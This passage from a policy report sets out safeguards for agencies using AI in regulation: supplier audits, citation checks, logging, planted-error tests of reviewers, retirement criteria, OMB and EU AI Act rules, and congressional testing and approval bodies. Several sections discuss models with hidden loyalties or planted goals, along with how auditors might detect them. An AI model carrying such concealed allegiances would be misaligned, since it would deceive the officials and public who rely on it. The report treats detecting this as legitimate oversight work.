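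Independent auditors should also examine the tools and the company behind them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose standards for private auditors of leading AI developers, and a governance body could apply the same standards to the auditors of the AI tools it uses. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between industry and auditing, in either direction. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's, though the company could correct factual errors. Brundage and colleagues also want urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the company's fees.

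Independent auditing is of little use without access. For the most thorough audits, they recommend access to the model's internals, training process and governance records, and interviews with staff. Companies could protect their secrets by letting a few auditors read sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. Another suggestion is to have an AI system summarise material too sensitive to share, but the audit would then depend partly on another model that someone has to check.

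The proposal defines four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, a time-limited audit of a particular system. The second, a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, gives auditors more private information and covers the whole company. The third and fourth aren't feasible yet. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. For now, even a good audit can't prove that a supplier has no hidden influence over its model. Thorough audits are also expensive, so a small agency would probably have to share the cost or rely on an audit that someone else commissioned.

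### During use: checking, recording and disclosing

Checking every source is the simplest protection against invented references. The checker should open each source, confirm that it supports the sentence that cites it, and sign the entry. If each check takes 15 minutes, a rule with 400 citations takes 100 hours. The agency can save time by removing citations it doesn't need, but it should not check only a random sample, which can easily miss a handful of fakes.

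Before anyone sees the draft, reviewers can list the situations the rule should cover. Applying the draft to each one can then reveal missing clauses, which citation checks don't catch. For a law on testing AI models, the list might include a model that a company uses only internally, an open-weight model that another firm has modified, and several small models that become dangerous in combination. Writing the list takes perhaps a day. It also makes reviewers decide what they want before they read a persuasive text, though it can't reveal a gap that none of them thought of.

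A log lets people investigate a decision later. It should record the exact prompt, the model version, the documents the model used, every output and the changes people made. Staff will ask fewer frank questions if they expect strangers to read their questions, so an agency might keep some logs confidential for a period.

US guidance requires only part of this. The National Archives advises agencies to keep AI material that they rely on for decisions, circulate or use for official business, according to *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026). But they do not have to keep material used for "personal convenience", such as unused query results. An official who asks for ten justifications for a decision and publishes one could treat the other nine as unused, although those nine would show that the decision came first. Agencies also do not have to retain unmodified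 commercial products such as ChatGPT, so years later they might have the prompt but be unable to run it on the model that answered it.

Disclosing AI use lets outsiders look for the kinds of errors AI makes. A useful notice names the model, identifies the parts of the document it helped with, and describes how people checked them. Opponents may use the notice to attack a sound rule, which gives officials a reason to say as little as possible. Readers learn nothing from the notice if every document carries the same sentence that staff "may have used AI tools".

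Experiments show that trained reviewers accept many wrong suggestions, so naming a reviewer is not enough. The agency should produce only as many drafts as reviewers have time to check, and reviewers need the authority to reject a draft without justifying the delay. The agency can test reviewers by adding, say, 20 known errors to their drafts over a few months. If they find only 12, it has good reason to slow down. Someone must reliably remove the planted errors before publication, and reviewers may learn to recognise them. If a model sorts public comments, staff should also read a random sample of those it ranks as unimportant.

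### After use: appeals, incidents and updates

People affected by a decision may notice errors that its makers miss. Karanicolas describes an algorithm in Arkansas that determined people's healthcare. Patients realised its results were wrong while officials and the system's designers insisted it was working as intended. He suggests that a successful appeal, or a certain number of them, should trigger a new assessment of the whole system. Otherwise an agency may correct one company's case but leave the fault for every other company.

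Appeals take up staff time, and they mostly reveal errors that hurt someone who can recognise the cause. A developer wrongly found to have complied with the rules, for example, will not appeal. Incident reports can reveal some of the errors that appeals miss. Staff should record near misses as well as harm, and agencies that use the same model should share these records, since another agency may be about to make the same mistake. The GSA clause gives suppliers 72 hours to report a material violation of its terms, according to Wiley, but agencies also need reports from their own staff, who may hesitate to admit that they trusted a wrong answer.

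A tool can also get worse after it passes its tests. The GSA clause requires suppliers to report within seven days any material change that significantly increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes answers less truthful. This depends on the supplier noticing the change and considering it material. An agency can run its own weekly check on 50 cases that the model previously got right. If an update makes the model fail on 5% of such cases, the check has about a 92% chance of catching at least one failure. Any failure should prompt a full retest on cases the supplier has not seen.

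Audit results should expire in the same way. Brundage and colleagues propose that an auditor state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when one of those conditions changes. This keeps people from relying on outdated reports, but it could leave an agency without a valid audit for much of the year if the supplier updates its model often. Keeping an older version for longer would reduce that problem, but the agency would miss improvements.

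### After use: a manual fallback and an end date

An agency can preserve its staff's skills by having them do some cases without AI. If AI makes analysts twice as fast and they do one case in ten without it, the team's output falls by about 9%. In return, the agency keeps people who can take over and gets new cases with known answers for its next validation test. A written emergency plan takes less staff time but may fail if nobody has practised it.

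Karanicolas says agencies must plan for a tool's retirement before they adopt it. Once an agency has spent a lot of time and money on a system, its managers may keep it so that the investment doesn't look wasted. They may also excuse its failures, since research suggests that people who work with AI tend to be more tolerant of its mistakes. He adds that ordinary risk assessments tend not to conclude that a project should stop, because they aim to find conditions under which it can go ahead. He recommends "exit ramps", plans for phasing out a system without suddenly disrupting the agency's work.

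For example, the agency could decide in advance to retire its report-checking model if the model's error rate exceeds 3% in two consecutive quarterly tests. Managers could still change the rule later, but only openly. The agency may have to pay some of the cost of retirement even when the supplier is at fault. Will reports that if the government ends a contract for cause, the GSA clause limits the supplier's liability for decommissioning costs to 25% of the value of the affected order.

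The agency must also find the earlier decisions that depended on the tool, which it can do only if it kept logs. Karanicolas warns that if a court eventually finds an AI tool unreliable, the ruling could cast doubt on years of enforcement. An agency therefore often loses less by retiring a failing tool early than by defending it.

### What US guidance requires

The main US guidance is OMB's April 2025 memorandum, which replaced a 2024 version. It applies to federal executive agencies, including independent regulators, but not to Congress, state governments or private companies. Most agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. Stricter rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or significant effect on matters such as people's rights, health or public safety. A use can count as high-impact even when a person is involved.

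For high-impact uses, agencies must test the AI before deployment, write an impact assessment and have it reviewed by someone who did not help develop the system. They must also monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight and give affected people access to appeals where appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they do all this, and they must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. The memorandum does not require them to keep staff who can do the work by hand, or to use evaluators from different model families.

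It is less clear how the memorandum applies to AI governance. It does not cover "regulatory actions designed to prescribe law or policy regarding non-agency uses of AI". The natural reading is that the memorandum does not cover a rule for private AI developers but does cover the chatbot that helps an agency draft it. A footnote makes this distinction for enforcement. An AI product that an agency is investigating is not covered, but the same product is covered if the agency uses it to investigate someone else. No footnote makes the distinction for rule-drafting, so an agency could argue that the exclusion applies to its drafting tools too.

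Even if the memorandum covers the chatbot, its stricter requirements may not apply. OMB lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact, and drafting rules is not among them. The list is not exhaustive, but officials can say that their own judgement, not the model's draft, was the principal basis for the rule. The test for the stricter requirements is narrower than the memorandum's own description of the risks, which includes cases where AI "merely informs" a decision or where the people involved don't realise how much it influenced them.

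The memorandum covers only some model evaluation. It excludes work on general methods for testing AI, and most basic and applied research. It includes AI that an agency uses to carry out enforcement, so it would cover an AI system that tests a developer's model for a breach of the law. If the agency relied mainly on that system in a decision about public safety, the use would probably be high-impact. OMB also presumes that AI used to decide or enforce export controls is high-impact, which would include a system that decides whether a company may export model weights.

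Exceptions weaken these protections. Limited pilot programmes are exempt from the minimum practices if an agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that the requirement would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical work. The agency must report each waiver to OMB and normally publish a summary. According to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security's own policy goes further and lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement, even a ban on a particular use. A waiver for emergencies is sensible, but one official should not be able to lift every safeguard.

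FAS, an American science policy organisation, warns of a growing risk of fragmented governance, with uneven protection for the people most affected by government AI. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reports that no federal purchasing rule covers how agencies may use AI to evaluate companies' bids. So a federal agency could probably use a chatbot to draft a testing rule for AI companies without having to validate the chatbot first, though ordinary administrative law would still require the agency to give adequate reasons for the rule.

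### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act covers public bodies as well as companies, and it applies its strictest duties to a list of high-risk uses. The list includes some uses in policing, migration and public benefits, as well as systems that help judges interpret the law. It does not name legislative drafting or the testing of AI models. A listed system can be exempt from these duties if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not profile people.

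For most listed uses, a public body must assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses the system. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for the uses described here. A public body should check the current timetable before relying on them.

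A separate provision is more relevant to rule-drafting. Anyone who uses AI to generate text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose this, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Official documents will usually meet that exception, even if the review was hasty. So neither the EU nor the United States has a rule that ensures the public is told when AI has helped to write a regulation.

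### A testing body that answers to Congress

An agency's own safeguards offer little protection if its leaders want a model that favours them. Dillingham and colleagues therefore propose that Congress create a technical team outside the executive branch to check whether the models government uses have hidden loyalties. The team would report its findings to Congress and, where possible, the public. It could sit within an existing congressional agency or a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology until it lost its funding.

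Secrecy strengthens the case for such a team. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reports that many details of the US government's new process for handling advanced AI remain confidential. A congressional team with security clearance could examine classified tests without publishing them. Developers who routinely submit to outside tests might also benefit, because if an official asked them to build a hidden loyalty into a system, they could reply that the testers would probably find it.

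A congressional team that could only question the models might find very little, since the auditors who uncovered a planted goal needed the weights and training data. Congress would have to require developers to provide that access, and it would have to fund staff who could use it. Karanicolas also points out that a body outside the executive is freer to criticise it but less able to make it change. The team could publish a finding and recommend that an agency stop using a model, but someone else would have to enforce the recommendation.

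The team could also be misused for political ends. The new GSA clause allows the government to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what this meant and worried that officials might use it to reject suppliers whose content they chose to call ideological. A committee chair who dislikes a company could abuse a search for "disloyal" models in the same way.

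Narrow, published tests would reduce this danger. The team could give a model several hundred pairs of complaints that differ only in which party's official they concern, and check whether its advice changes. Either party could repeat the test. It would not detect every hidden loyalty, but a majority would find it hard to manipulate without the other side noticing. Such a testing body seems worth creating even if its early results are modest, because it can't block any agency's work and Congress could expand it if it proves useful.

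### Congressional approval for major deployments

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes that Congress name certain "Protected Use Cases" and ban advanced AI from them by default. The president could then request an exception for a particular system, describing its design, safeguards, users and test results. Congress would negotiate changes and vote on the exception as an ordinary law. Officials who deliberately deployed a system without approval would face civil and criminal penalties, as would suppliers who deliberately helped them.

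Having legislators approve an AI system would resemble the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. The Senate can't vet every civil servant, but each of them can do only limited damage, and many would resist an illegal order. O'Keefe argues that if one AI system can do the work of a whole department, its design matters at least as much as the choice of the person in charge. Congress also can't write rules in advance for every choice the designers will make, but legislators can more easily judge a specific system with its test results in front of them.

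The candidates for protection are criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of the military at home. Many agencies could be entirely exempt, and Congress would approve narrow AI systems and all development and testing in advance. Drafting AI rules is not a candidate for protection, so an AI regulator would not need approval to write a testing standard with a chatbot, though it might need approval to use a system to investigate crimes by developers.

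Delay is a serious objection. If Congress takes eight months to approve a system and the supplier updates the underlying model every two months, the approved version will be several updates old when it enters service. O'Keefe would let Congress specify permitted changes in advance, such as security fixes and better user interfaces. A new underlying model is a harder case because it can behave differently even if the system's purpose stays the same. Congress could allow such an update on the condition that the new version passes the tests used to approve the original.

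If the government could use only the AI tools that Congress had approved, a deadlocked Congress might approve none, and the government would lose useful ones. Under the present arrangement, deadlock leaves the executive free to deploy what it likes. The choice of default therefore matters more than the details of the procedure. A ban by default is easier to justify where abuse could help a government stay in power than where the main danger is a badly drafted rule that the agency can amend.

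O'Keefe acknowledges that Congress is polarised and lacks expertise, and proposes giving it a new research office with separate majority and minority staff and some shared nonpartisan experts. Each party would have advisers it trusted, but the two staffs might reach opposite conclusions about the same system. The check would be weakest when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, because the majority could approve a system that favoured its own president. An expiry date, which O'Keefe suggests for particularly risky systems, would at least force a later Congress to vote again.

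Requiring this procedure for all government AI would cause more delay than the procedure is worth. It makes more sense for a few systems with powers of arrest, surveillance or force, and Congress could try it on one of them first. The testing body and the agency's own safeguards are better suited to ordinary AI governance work.

### Matching harms to safeguards

| Harm | Main safeguards | What can still go wrong |
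|---|---|---|
| Invented sources | A person opens and signs off every citation | The source is real, but the checker misreads it |
| Missing clauses and weak reasoning | A list of test situations written before the draft; enough time for review | Nobody thinks of the situation that matters |
| Errors that AI evaluators share | Planted faults; a different model family; tests that a program can rerun | The real faults are unlike the planted ones |
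| Reasons nobody can check | Logs that include discarded outputs; specific disclosure | The real motive never appears in the log |
| Influence from the supplier | An agency-run copy; the right to test and suspend; independent auditors | All the available models favour the industry |
| Hidden loyalty to officials | A testing body outside the executive, with access to weights and training data | Congress doesn't act on its findings |
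| Useful comments lost among AI-written ones | Staff read a random sample of those the model ranks low | The sample misses the important comment |
| A decision nobody can answer for | A named official with time and authority to reject the draft; appeals | People harmed by a missing rule have nothing to appeal against |
| A tool that gets worse after an update | Weekly checks; a full retest; findings that expire | The new errors affect cases that nobody tests |
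| Lost skill and dependence on the tool | Regular work without AI; retirement criteria set in advance | Managers relax the criteria when the tool fails |
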